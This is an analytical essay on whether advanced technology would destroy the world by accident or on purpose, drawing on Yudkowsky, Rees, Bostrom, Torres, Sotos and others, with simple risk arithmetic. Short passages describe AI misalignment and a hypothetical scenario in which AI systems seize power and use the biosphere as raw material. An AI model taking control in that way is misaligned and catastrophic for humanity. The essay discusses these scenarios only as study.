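# Would advanced technology destroy the world on purpose or by accident?

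## The argument that nobody would knowingly destroy the world

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills all humans or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an example of the second kind. For most of history, the serious risks were natural, such as asteroids and very large volcanic eruptions. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Cirkovic (2008), concluded that the most likely global disasters now all seem to come from human activity, especially industry and advanced technology.

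Whether people would destroy the world on purpose or by accident affects which precautions would help. Guards, background checks and the threat of punishment work against people who want to do harm. They do little about a well-meaning scientist who has misjudged an experiment, but outside review or a slower pace might help in that case.

In the 2008 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on the theory of safe AI at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, argued that almost nobody would knowingly destroy the world, because almost everybody needs it for something. This could be called the dependence argument, since it is based on what people's goals depend on.

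### The argument and its premises

Yudkowsky makes this argument in a single paragraph at the start of *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgement of Global Risks*, a chapter on the psychology of errors in judgement. He writes that, other things being equal, not many people would prefer to destroy the world. Even stock villains such as faceless corporations, meddling governments and reckless scientists need a world in which to pursue profit, order or tenure. If extinction came slowly enough to allow a moment for reflection, he expects that the people responsible would be shocked by what they had done. He concludes that "if the Earth is destroyed, it will probably be by mistake." The paragraph predates the book and appears in the same words in a draft dated August 31, 2006 (Yudkowsky, 2006).

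Set out in steps, the reasoning looks like this:

1. Anyone in a position to destroy the world has goals.
2. Those goals need a world to pursue them in.
3. The actor sees this and acts on it.
4. The actor knows what the act will do.
5. An actor of whom all four are true will not destroy the world. The first three are true of nearly everyone, so if somebody does destroy it, the fourth was probably false, and the destruction was a mistake.

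Yudkowsky does not think the fourth premise is generally true, and he expects it to be the one that fails. The rest of his chapter is in effect his evidence for this, a survey of experiments on overconfidence and related faults.

Critics can dispute premises 1 and 2. Someone so despairing that nothing matters to them any more is a counterexample to premise 1. Premise 2 fails for an omnicidal person, who wants all or almost all humans dead, because destroying the world achieves that goal. It may also fail for believers whose hopes lie in another world. In his foreword to the 2008 book, the astronomer Martin Rees mentions the Heaven's Gate cult, whose members killed themselves in the hope that a spaceship would carry them somewhere higher. But that case is ambiguous, because an outsider would say that the members had a false belief about what their act would do. On that view, premise 4 fails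 in their case, which strictly supports Yudkowsky's argument.

Nuclear deterrence makes premise 3 harder to defend. Leaders who threaten retaliation value the world as much as anyone does, but they have committed themselves in advance to an act that could wreck it. Yudkowsky's own chapter gives a milder reason to doubt the premise. In a passage that Bostrom and Cirkovic quote, he observes that people who would never hurt a child will hear of a threat to the whole species and reply that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. He offers this as a symptom of how badly people think about very large numbers, and such remarks are weak evidence of what people would do. Still, they suggest that people have to think about the attachment in premise 3 before they act on it.

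One objection is that even if all the premises are true of nearly everyone, a few exceptions would suffice to destroy the world if enough people could do it. Bostrom later called these exceptions the "apocalyptic residual". Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder had already made the point about very advanced manufacturing in the 2008 book, where they judged that if many actors had the power to destroy the world, the likelihood that at least one of them was insane was "not small".

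Symbols make it easier to see how this last objection bears on the conclusion. Let *m* be the chance, over some period, that somebody destroys the world by mistake, and *k* the chance that somebody does it knowingly. Yudkowsky's conclusion is that *m* is greater than *k*, or equivalently that *m*/(*m* + *k*) is more than one half. With invented figures, *m* could be 2% a century and *k* 1%, or *m* could be 0.002% and *k* 0.001%. The conclusion holds in both cases, though a 1% chance of deliberate extinction would be appalling. Because the argument only compares the two probabilities and doesn't estimate either, it gives no reason to worry less about deliberate destruction.

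Premises 1 to 3 are also not enough to establish the comparison, because they can only lower *k*. They don't show that *m* is high, and if both kinds of destruction were nearly impossible, *k* could still be the larger of the two. Yudkowsky relies on the psychology to show that *m* is high.

The argument also depends on what "destroy" means. It works best against extinction, which leaves nobody with a world to use, and much less well against permanent ruin. In a chapter of the same book, the economist Bryan Caplan discusses totalitarian government as a global risk, including the prospect that new technology might make such a regime last. A dictator who meant to rule for ever would still have the world he needed, so all four premises could be true of him and he would go ahead anyway.

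### The button

Yudkowsky returned to the point in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his second chapter for the book. Yudkowsky (2006) wrote in the draft that few people would push a button they clearly knew would cause a global catastrophe. He is alarmed instead by a person who feels sure that the button does something else.

The destruction button has since become a convenient thought experiment about who would end the world if it took one easy act. It isolates motive by removing the need for skill, money and helpers. But it also leaves out the complexity of a real catastrophe, which would probably take many steps and many people. Most of them would see only their own part, and none would be told explicitly what the outcome would be.

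Yudkowsky describes how AI researchers might press the button without knowing it. Suppose they build a system by keeping whatever algorithms work, without deeply understanding how the whole fits together. They believe the result will be friendly, but they have no clear picture of the processes that would make it so, or even of what they mean by "friendly". Yudkowsky compares them to alchemists, who knew why they wanted gold but couldn't explain why a given mixture should turn lead into gold rather than gold into lead. Civil engineers do better because they choose a design they can analyse and then add a safety margin. They only need to predict how that design will behave, not how any arbitrary structure would.

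He narrows the claim by adding that researchers who don't know how to build a friendly AI are a deadly danger only if they are confident that they know how.

Yudkowsky's chapter on biases describes a similar imaginary case. Substance P is an explosive that could wreck the planet if a strong enough radio signal set it off. The world's leading expert estimates the threshold at around 4,000 terawatts and is 99% confident that it lies above 500. Asked whether 10 terawatts could set it off, he says that is impossible. Yudkowsky comments that this way of questioning an expert looks perfectly reasonable but is extremely open to human error. Someone who relied on the expert's answer and switched on a 10-terawatt transmitter could destroy the world by accident, despite needing it for their own goals and having taken advice.

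Later literature on AI makes a similar distinction between misuse, which is harm that a person intends and uses a technology to cause, and misalignment, which is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its makers and users did not intend. Yudkowsky's researchers are headed for misalignment, and Bostrom and Cirkovic's introduction to the book describes the two ways he thinks they could get there. In philosophical failure, the builders give the system a target that sounds good but is worthless or terrible. In technical failure, the target is fine but the system they build pursues something else.

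### Terror and error

Rees (2003) had earlier made a similar distinction in *Our Final Hour*, whose chapter on the new century's threats is titled "terror and error". Terror is catastrophe that somebody causes on purpose, and error is catastrophe by mistake. His foreword to the 2008 book repeats the pair. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) later held a panel discussion on the legacy of *Our Final Hour*. The announcement, *Global Justice and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2020), credits Rees with showing that mistakes deserve at least as much worry as malice, and that many researchers pay too little attention to the safety of their own work.

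Rees nearly agrees with Yudkowsky on the ranking, but the two men have different culprits in mind. Yudkowsky lists companies, governments and working scientists, all people with careers and budgets, and includes no terrorists or lone fanatics. Rees, in the foreword, is concerned with the power that new technology gives individuals and small groups. He writes that a biological attack would need no organized network, just "a fanatic or a weirdo" with the mentality of someone who writes computer viruses, which he likens to an arsonist's. He asks whether a global village can cope with its village idiots when even one could be too many. The dependence argument is strongest for a corporation and weakest for an arsonist, so a reader's view of it will depend heavily on which of them seems more likely to get the means to destroy the world.

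Neither scheme easily covers harm that nobody in particular causes, either. Rees's foreword has a separate category for humanity's collective actions, headed by climate change. In an essay on the limits of the terror-and-error pair, Jones (2023) argues that work on global catastrophe has been good at studying what individuals and small groups might do, and she uses climate change to argue for considering justice as well. People who burn coal are not trying to warm the planet, but by now they can hardly be unaware that burning it does so.

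The 2008 book is organized along these lines. One part covers risks from unintended consequences, including climate change, pandemics, AI and particle-accelerator accidents. Another covers risks from hostile acts, including nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, biotechnology, nanotechnology and totalitarianism. Bostrom and Cirkovic concede that the division is for convenience and that the placing of a given risk is "often fairly arbitrary". For example, two chapters in the part on hostile acts also cover accidents. The nuclear chapter discusses a global war that starts by mistake, and the biotechnology chapter discusses laboratory accidents. Counting chapters would therefore be a poor way to judge whether hostile acts or accidents are the greater danger.

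The book places AI among the unintended consequences because, in Yudkowsky's account, its builders mean well. The section on hostile acts has no chapter on people who use AI as a weapon.

### Between purpose and accident

Criminal law needs exact distinctions between purpose and accident because a person's punishment can depend on them. In 1962 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practising lawyers and academics, published its Model Penal Code as a pattern for state legislatures. The Code has four grades of fault. A person causes a result purposely if they consciously aimed to cause it, and knowingly if they were practically certain it would follow, whether or not they wanted it. They cause it recklessly if they were aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ran it anyway, and negligently if they were unaware of such a risk but should have been aware of it. For recklessness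 and negligence, their conduct must also fall far short of what an ordinary careful or law-abiding person would do.

The button can illustrate all four. One man presses it because he wants everybody dead. Another presses it for a prize, knowing that everybody will die. A third presses it for the same prize, having worked out that there is one chance in twenty of killing everybody. The fourth thinks it is the light switch, in a building full of warning signs that he never read. (Below negligence there is a fifth case, which is no fault at all: he read every sign and they were wrong.)

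The dependence argument works very well against the second man, who needs a world to spend his prize in. It works against the first only if omnicidal people are rare. It offers no reassurance about the third and fourth, and Yudkowsky does not claim that it does.

"Mistake" is a strange word for what the third man did, since he understood the odds and lost. His need for a world restrains him only weakly. Suppose that he gains *G* if all goes well, loses *L* if the world ends, and puts the chance of disaster at *p*. If he cares only about his own expected gain, he presses whenever (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, which is the same as *p* being less than *G*/(*G* + *L*). Even if the world is worth ninety-nine times as much to him as the prize, he will accept any risk below 1%. His estimate of *p* may also be far too low, and *L* leaves out what the other eight billion people stand to lose.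 Premises 1 to 3 can be entirely true of him, but the argument fails to rule him out at premise 4, because he knows what the act might do without knowing what it will do.

Ordinary speech follows neither the Code nor Yudkowsky. *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, a 2003 paper by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, reports an experiment on how people use the word "intentionally". Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In the first, the vice-president of a company tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will raise profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. Of the people who read this story, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. The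 second story was the same, except that the programme helped the environment. The chairman was just as indifferent, but 77% of the people who read it said that he did not help the environment intentionally.

The chairman's aims and knowledge are the same in both stories, and only whether the side effect is good or bad differs. Psychologists and philosophers have argued ever since about why that should matter. The chairman closely resembles Yudkowsky's faceless corporation, which does damage while pursuing profit. Under the Code, he caused the harm knowingly but not purposely, yet most people would say he did it on purpose. So two people can agree on every fact about how a catastrophe came about and still disagree over whether it was deliberate, because one is describing aims and the other is assigning blame. Under both schemes, a foreseen side effect is not an accident.

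### Whose intent, and to kill whom

A more recent taxonomy covers only scenarios involving AI in which all or almost all humans are killed. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, calls such an event "omnicide". The term is narrower than "existential catastrophe" because it excludes permanent tyranny, and the paper also sets aside extinction through falling birth rates. Critch and Tsimerman first divide omnicides by whether an intent to kill lay behind them. They then classify the intentional ones by who held the intent, checking in order for states, institutions, individuals and AI systems. Each scenario goes into the first category it fits, so a plot shared by a government and its AI counts as the government's.

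They wrote a story for each of the five categories. The last column below applies Yudkowsky's question to them.

| What happens in the story | Category in Critch and Tsimerman's tree | Did any human aim at the death of all? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over the economy and politics, farming stops paying, and most people starve | Unintentional | No |
| Rival countries hand border defence to drones with fixed red lines, and the counterattacks escalate into world war | Intentional, by states | No |
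| A robotics company at war with governments releases a lethal disease, holding back a vaccine for its staff and as a bargaining chip | Intentional, by an institution | No, though it was ready to kill on a vast scale |
| Small groups who want humanity gone rehearse an attack in simulated worlds and then carry it out | Intentional, by individuals | Yes |
| AI systems seize power, build an economy that runs without people, and use the biosphere as raw material | Intentional, by AI | No |

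Four of the five are intentional, but a human being wants everyone dead in only one of them. The gap comes from Critch and Tsimerman's rule that if somebody means to kill some people and almost everybody dies as a result, the whole omnicide counts as intentional. They support the rule with the legal doctrine of transferred intent. In its textbook form, a gunman who means to kill one person and kills another instead is as guilty of murder as if he had killed his target. Extending the doctrine from one bystander to the human race is a large step, and a court would use it to decide whether the gunman was guilty, not what he foresaw.

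The drone war shows the effect of this rule. The leaders in that story want to look tough and hold their borders. They know they need the world, and they have no idea where the automatic counterattacks will end. Their war is a very good example of destruction by mistake, as Yudkowsky's argument would predict, yet the tree places it under intent. The case of the company with the vaccine also falls under intent, with less excuse. Neither placement is wrong, because a person who wants to know where to intervene has good reason to ask who first decided to kill. But a long list of "intentional" omnicides should not count against the dependence argument, since most of the actors on it would have been horrified by the outcome.

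Applied strictly, the rule would reach further than it does in the paper. In the unintentional story, the machines kill human protesters as pests, which looks like an intent to kill some people. In the AI story, a large part of humanity dies in a war between people who accept the new rulers and people who reject them. These people mean to kill other humans, and the rule checks for human intent before AI intent. One can keep both stories in their current categories by requiring that the intended killings cause the other deaths. They don't in the first story, where most of the victims starve. The second story is harder to classify because the war leaves the AI systems in control of the survivors.

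That last category also doesn't match the older scheme. The 2008 book classifies AI under unintended consequences, while Critch and Tsimerman classify an AI that exterminates people under intentional killing. The event could be the same in both, because the first classification is based on the builders' intent and the second on the system's. Yudkowsky's premises fit the builders well enough, but whether such an AI would need a world with people in it is a separate question.

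## The arithmetic of many people with access

The number of people with the means to destroy the world affects both the danger from the few exceptions to the dependence argument and the danger from mistakes.

### The chance that at least one person acts

Suppose that *N* people each have a destruction button, and that each has the same chance *p* of pressing it during some period, such as a decade. Any one of them leaves it alone with probability 1 − *p*. If they act independently, meaning that what one person does has no bearing on what another does, these probabilities multiply, and everybody leaves the button alone with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. So the chance that at least one person presses it is

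1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

When *p* is small, this is approximately 1 − e^(−*Np*), where e is about 2.718. The chance then depends almost entirely on *Np*, the expected number of presses. It is 9.5% when *Np* is 0.1, 63% when *Np* is 1, and 99.3% when *Np* is 5.

The same arithmetic applies when people differ. Suppose that in a group of 10,000, 9,990 would never press the button and the other ten have a 10% chance each. The chance that somebody presses it is 65%, even though the typical member's chance is zero.

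Émile Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, applies the arithmetic to accidents by imagining an Earth of 10 billion people, of whom only 500 have access to a "doomsday button". Each of the 500 has a 1% chance per decade of pushing it by accident. The probability that none of them pushes it in a decade is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the chance of destruction within that time is about 99.3%.

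In another version of the example, Torres gives the button to all 10 billion people as an app on their phones. Nobody wants to use it, but each person has a 0.000001% chance (one in 100 million) of setting it off by mistake during the century. *Np* is then 100, and the world's chance of surviving the century is about 4 in 10^44. For even odds of survival, each person's chance of a mistake would have to fall to about one in 14 billion.

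The arithmetic in both examples is right, but the results depend heavily on the inputs. A 1% chance per decade is very high for a mistake that would end the world, since anybody who owned such a button would presumably guard against pressing it by accident. If the 500 people each had a chance of one in 100,000 instead, the total risk would be 0.5% per decade. Torres also assumes that such a button exists and that a single slip could set it off. The examples show that good intentions would not be enough under those assumptions, but they don't show that the assumptions hold in the real world.

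The formula is the same for malice. If each of the 500 people had a 1% chance of pressing the button on purpose, the chance that at least one of them would press it would again be 99.3%.

### Who could do it by mistake

Torres has also argued that error may be a greater threat than terror because more people could commit it. Anyone with access to a dangerous technology could cause a disaster by mistake, but most of them would never do so on purpose.

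This is true of a button, but less clearly true of a technology that somebody has to build. A person might know how to make a weapon that nobody could assemble by accident, and never go near the materials. That person could cause the disaster deliberately but has practically no chance of causing it by mistake. Other people might lack the skill to cause a disaster on purpose but still cause one by mishandling something that others had made, so in general neither group contains the other.

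Even where Torres's claim holds, it compares numbers of people, not the risk they pose. Suppose that, over a decade, a careful worker has a one in 100,000 chance of making a fatal mistake, and a malicious person with access has an even chance of carrying out a fatal attack. The malicious person then adds as much risk as 50,000 careful workers.

Torres separates the two kinds of risk by imagining two worlds. In world A, virtually every citizen has access to many weapons that could destroy everything, but all the citizens are "peaceniks". World B has only one such weapon, but the quarter of the population who can use it are psychopaths. Torres judges world B the riskier place to live, and concludes that an estimate of risk has to consider the people as well as the tools. Torres adds that if everyone were as peaceful as in world A, it would not matter much if these technologies spread. This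 is hard to reconcile with the 500-person example, because a planet of armed pacifists would have far more accidents than 500 people. Torres concedes this a few lines later, observing that there seems to be no link between moral character and avoiding errors.

### Error and malice in an invented case

An example with both risks in it shows how they compare. All of its figures are invented.

Suppose that 10,000 people have access to a technology that could destroy the world, and that each has a one in 100,000 chance per decade of doing so by mistake. Suppose also that one person in 100,000 is malicious, and that half of the malicious people with access try to destroy the world within the decade. The chance of a deliberate attempt is then one in 200,000 per person per decade.

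| | Chance per person per decade | *Np* | Chance that at least one person does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By mistake | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| On purpose | 1 in 200,000 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| By mistake, after errors fall tenfold | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |

At first, a mistake is about twice as likely as a deliberate act. If better training and equipment then cut the error rate to a tenth, while the rate of deliberate acts stays the same, the combined risk falls from 13.9% to 5.8% per decade. But a deliberate act is now about five times as likely as a mistake, so Yudkowsky's conclusion that destruction would probably come by mistake, which was true at first, no longer holds.

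If one in 100,000 people is malicious, a group of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no malicious people. A survey of the group would almost certainly find that everyone wanted the world to continue.

Suppose *N* people have access. Let *r* be each person's chance of making a fatal mistake, *s* the share of people who are malicious, and *a* the chance that a malicious person with access acts. The chance of destruction by mistake is then 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*, and the chance of deliberate destruction is 1 − (1 − *sa*)^*N*. Destruction by mistake is more likely exactly when *r* is greater than *sa*.

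That condition does not include *N*, so giving more people access raises both risks without changing which is larger, provided that the newcomers are as careful and benign as the people who already had access. With enough people, both *m* and *k* come close to 100%, and it is more useful to ask whether a fatal mistake or a deliberate act would happen first. The chance that the first fatal act is a mistake is about *r*/(*r* + *sa*), whatever the size of the group. In the invented case, the improvement in safety lowers this chance from two thirds to one sixth.

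The case assumes that everyone with access is equally capable, but people differ enormously in money, skill and equipment, and destruction may take many steps. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modeled biological risk to see whether the many people with few resources are more dangerous than the few with a great deal of power. They assume that an actor's power affects the chance of success at each step, and that a small number of actors are far more powerful than the rest. In their model, the likely culprit is a powerful actor, even though weak ones are much more numerous. But with fewer steps, weak actors quickly become the likelier source.

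A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a strong actor succeeds at each step 90% of the time and a weak one 30%, and there are a thousand weak actors for each strong one. The strong actor is three times as likely to complete one step, so it is 3^10, or about 59,000, times as likely to complete ten, which more than makes up for being outnumbered a thousand to one. With only three steps, the strong actor is just 27 times as likely to succeed as any one weak actor, and the weak actors together would succeed about 37 times as often. So the number of people who might want to destroy the world is not very informative without knowing how hard it would be, and a technology that removes steps can change who is most dangerous.

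### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by Bostrom, is the best-known treatment of what happens when destruction becomes easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

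His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition, which is roughly how the world is now, has three features:

- States can't watch people closely enough to reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are highly illegal.
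- Countries have no reliable way of solving global problems together when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Those few are the apocalyptic residual, the exceptions to the dependence argument.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. An event of that size would be far worse than the two world wars, but it might not be an existential catastrophe, and he mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis that would require one. Evidence for the ordinary version is therefore not necessarily evidence that anyone could destroy the world. He claims only that nobody could reasonably be confident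 that the hypothesis is false.

His main illustration is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had required only glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could try to keep the secret, but he would have to explain the danger to other physicists to get them to stop publishing, and others would make the discovery anyway. A government could close every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would wonder why. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Bostrom expects that many cities would be lost. In the version he calls optimistic, the state survives by using informants, police raids and summary executions.

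No single person in this scenario can destroy civilization, because one bomb destroys one city. The danger comes from the number of people who would each use one. Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no punishment would deter, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If people's characters vary independently, the chance element in the formula almost disappears with so many people, because the actual number would rarely differ from 8,000 by more than a couple of hundred.

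The number of people required also depends on how much damage each can do. Bostrom describes a case in which five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear device, and he thinks most cities would probably survive that. If the same effort could instead produce a biological agent able to kill billions from a single release, he thinks civilization would probably be gone within a few years.

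All of these people act on purpose. Bostrom treats accidents separately, as cases where a technology has a hidden flaw and even well-coordinated people would go ahead with it, wrongly believing that the benefits outweighed the harms. Torres's world, in which a great many people each have a small chance of a slip, falls between Bostrom's categories. Bostrom does observe in a note, though, that when many actors can each take a step alone, the chance that somebody takes it approaches certainty as their number grows. One cause is the unilateralist's curse, in which the person who most overrates an act decides for everybody.

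Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, contrasts Bostrom's idea with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even under present conditions. Many positions lie between the two, and Nielsen doubts that ordinary observation could decide among them, because they are claims about all possible future technology. He gives an example of how a vulnerable world could look safe. On a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, nobody would have seen a fire. Once the inhabitants had learned enough chemistry, one of them could start a fire that fed on the sand and the air and spread across the surface. (Nielsen says that he has not checked this in detail.) A curious student could start such a fire without any malice.

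### Whether the residual can shrink

Bostrom has little hope of making the world safe by changing what people want. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many willing people a future technology would require. It might take one, a hundred, or a hundred thousand, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty covers three to six orders of magnitude, halving removes 5% to 10% of the possibilities, which matches his estimate.

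In the invented case, by contrast, halving the share of malicious people would cut the risk of deliberate destruction from 4.9% to 2.5%. The results differ because Bostrom has in mind a technology that almost anyone can use, so thousands of willing people have access, while the invented case has 10,000 users and probably no malicious ones. Bostrom agrees that screening could help when access is this limited. He suggests that only specialists in a certain type of laboratory might at first be able to use a dangerous new technique, and that closer checks on applicants could provide a few years to prepare other defences.

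He argues that, in the long run, the only general protection against such weapons is extremely effective policing. He describes a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and software reports suspicious behaviour to human officers. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. He acknowledges that such a system could make tyranny more likely, and he does not claim that it would be desirable overall.

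Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that this treats the residual too much like a fixed list of people. Its membership changes, as that of the richest 1% does, so it makes sense to ask what experiences bring people into it. He thinks totalitarianism accounts for a significant fraction. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. As a young astrophysicist, she sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity and later invites an alien civilization to invade. Ćirković recommends deradicalization programmes and policies that limit totalitarian movements, and he warns that heavy surveillance could radicalize people and so enlarge the group it was meant to control.

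In the notation above, Bostrom's policing reduces *a*, the chance that a malicious person succeeds in acting, but Ćirković worries that it raises *s*, the share of people who are malicious. If surveillance stopped half of all attempts but doubled the number of people who wanted to make one, it would not reduce the risk. Ćirković's evidence that this would happen is thin. He cites scholars on the fascination with death in totalitarian movements, but his main case is a novel, and he does not estimate how many people any regime has turned against humanity as a whole. His more general point, that the share can change, does not need that evidence. A share of one in a million would at most describe particular societies at a particular time, and Bostrom gives no measurement of it.

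### How long a civilization would last

The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, turned the same arithmetic into a model of survival over time. He wanted to explain why astronomers have found no signs of other civilizations, so for him a civilization "ends" when it can no longer communicate across interstellar space, which need not mean extinction. The model has two parameters. *E* is the number of people, groups or states that control a means of ending civilization, and *P* is the chance per year that any one of them triggers it. They act independently, and the first trigger always succeeds. The chance of surviving *y* years is then

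(1 − *P*)^(*Ey*)

If *E* people have the means to destroy civilization and each has a probability *P* of using it in a given year, the median survival time is about 0.7/(*EP*) years. If a million people had the means and each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of using it, civilization would have even odds of lasting about 700 years. If the number of people with the means grows by 1% a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

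Sotos puts *E* at about two for nuclear weapons, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how large *E* might become for biotechnology, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for articles on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million distinct author names, of which roughly 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. He presents them as a pool of people with relevant skills, but says the number engineering organisms is certainly far smaller.

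Sotos concludes that the median survival time for human civilization is decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about psychology. But he has no measurement of *P*. If all 180,000 of the more prolific authors had the means, a *P* of one in ten million per year would give a median of about 39 years, and a *P* of one in a billion would give nearly 3,900. Neither the publication count nor anything else in the paper shows which figure is closer to the truth.

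His *P* also includes every reason somebody might trigger the disaster, on purpose or by accident. He lists hate and lust for power alongside stupidity, ineptitude and designs that are not fail-safe. In the notation of the invented case, *P* is roughly *r* + *sa* for a single year. The model can therefore give the same lifespan to a civilization of careful people with a few murderers and a civilization of kind but clumsy people. It can't show whether deliberate or accidental destruction is more likely.

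The result depends heavily on the assumption that the first trigger is final. Sotos describes a 2013 model by Cooper in which each of 10 billion people has a one in ten million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. The population in that model took 8,000 years on average to fall below 4,000, which Cooper counted as extinction. With the same *E* and *P*, Sotos's formula gives a median of about six hours. The difference is probably partly because the potential attackers in Cooper's model die along with everybody else, so attacks become rarer as the population shrinks, and the survivors have time to recover.

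### Where independence fails

People often make the same mistake because they use the same manual, software or wrong estimate, but every calculation so far has assumed that they act independently. Suppose that Torres's 500 people all rely on one instrument, which has a 1% chance per decade of failing and causing them all to press the button. Each person's chance of error is still 1%, but the chance that the world ends falls from 99.3% to 1%.

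Shared errors are a much worse problem when safety depends on people checking each other. If two people must agree before acting, and each has an independent one in 100 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000. If their errors always come from the same faulty instrument, which misleads them both at once, the chance is one in 100.

Uncertainty about the risk itself has a similar effect to a shared error. Suppose there is an even chance that all of the 500 have a 2% error rate and an even chance that the button does nothing. The average rate is still 1%, but the chance of disaster is about 50%. Sotos says that any spread in *P* around its average would make survival less likely than his model implies. That is true of real differences between people, but uncertainty about a value everybody shares makes survival more likely.

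Bostrom expects that the first attack with an easily made nuclear weapon would put the idea in everyone's mind, and more people would consider doing the same. Attacks would then come in clusters, and the risk would be higher than an estimate based on years without attacks. Imitation matters less for a button that would destroy the whole world than for weapons that destroy one city at a time, because nobody would be left to imitate the first person who pressed it. A failed or partial attempt could still inspire others.

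Defences, on the other hand, may improve after a first attempt. Nielsen points out that a technology's destructiveness depends on its surroundings. Fire, for example, is less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, a fire service and building laws. This matters because disaster is certain in the long run only if the risk stays above some minimum level. In the invented case, error and malice together start with an *Np* of 0.15 per decade. If that figure halved every decade, it would total only 0.3 over the whole future, and the chance that anyone ever destroyed the world would be about 26%.

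Sotos doubts that defences would keep up so well. There may be a great many possible attacks, each needing its own defence. Even after a remedy is invented, people must detect the attack, manufacture billions of doses, distribute them and decide in time to do all this. If the first successful attack leaves no chance to recover, the defence has to exist beforehand. Sotos therefore suggests that governments compare the time needed to develop a defence with the time it takes for the risk of disaster to reach 1%. If 10,000 people were able to act and each had a one in ten million chance of doing so per year, the risk would reach 1% in about ten years.

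## People who would press the button

Some people are exceptions to premise 2 of the dependence argument, that everyone's goals need a world. They are hard to count, partly because many people who seem to want the world to end turn out to want something less.

Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, argues that anyone who caused human extinction on purpose would have to be both suicidal and omnicidal, since they would die along with everyone else. Most violent people lack at least one of these traits. The Irish Republican Army, an example Torres uses elsewhere, wanted to reclaim Northern Ireland, which it could not do by annihilating humanity. Suicide bombers accept their own deaths but expect their group to benefit. Torres lists apocalyptic movements that wanted the world destroyed and others that chose mass suicide, but no notable group that combined the two.

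Torres sorts the agents who might cause an existential catastrophe into superintelligent machines, rogue states, religious terrorists, ecoterrorists and "idiosyncratic actors" with private reasons. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, look instead for ideologies that could lead a group to try to cause one. They find three plausible: "cathartic utopianism", which holds that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one; extreme environmentalism; and a strong form of negative utilitarianism, the view that morality is about reducing suffering.

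### What they want

Some believers put their hopes in another world, as the members of Heaven's Gate did, and so don't need this one. But the 39 members who killed themselves in March 1997 didn't try to kill anyone else.

Torres considers religious terrorists especially dangerous because they care more about the afterlife than this life. But many apocalyptic prophecies give believers tasks to complete on Earth before the end. The Islamic State, for example, expected to win a battle at the Syrian town of Dabiq and then conquer Istanbul. In August 2016, Torres listed the group among movements that had advocated "something along the lines of omnicide". That December, Torres wrote that using weapons of total destruction would interfere with the group's vision of Muslim control of the Middle East. The later description fits better, since the group was trying to govern territory.

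Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, is the usual example of a group that tried to end the world. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the movement had to set off the coming apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. In March 1995 Aum attacked the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, the group wanted to incite an apocalyptic war. But Aum taught that people with "great karma" would survive that war, as would those under its own protection. Mark Juergensmeyer, a scholar of religious violence who interviewed members after the attack, concluded that they hoped to be among the survivors who rebuilt the world.

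RISE, a small American group of the early 1970s, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. Chicago police arrested its two young founders in 1972, before the group had harmed anyone.

Neither group contradicts premise 2. Both needed a world with far fewer people in it, but they would have had good reason to refuse a button that killed everybody. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that RISE would have had to avoid any method that left the planet uninhabitable. But a group like this might misjudge its weapon and kill everyone when it meant to spare a thousand people. The extinction would then be an accident, even though the mass murder was deliberate.

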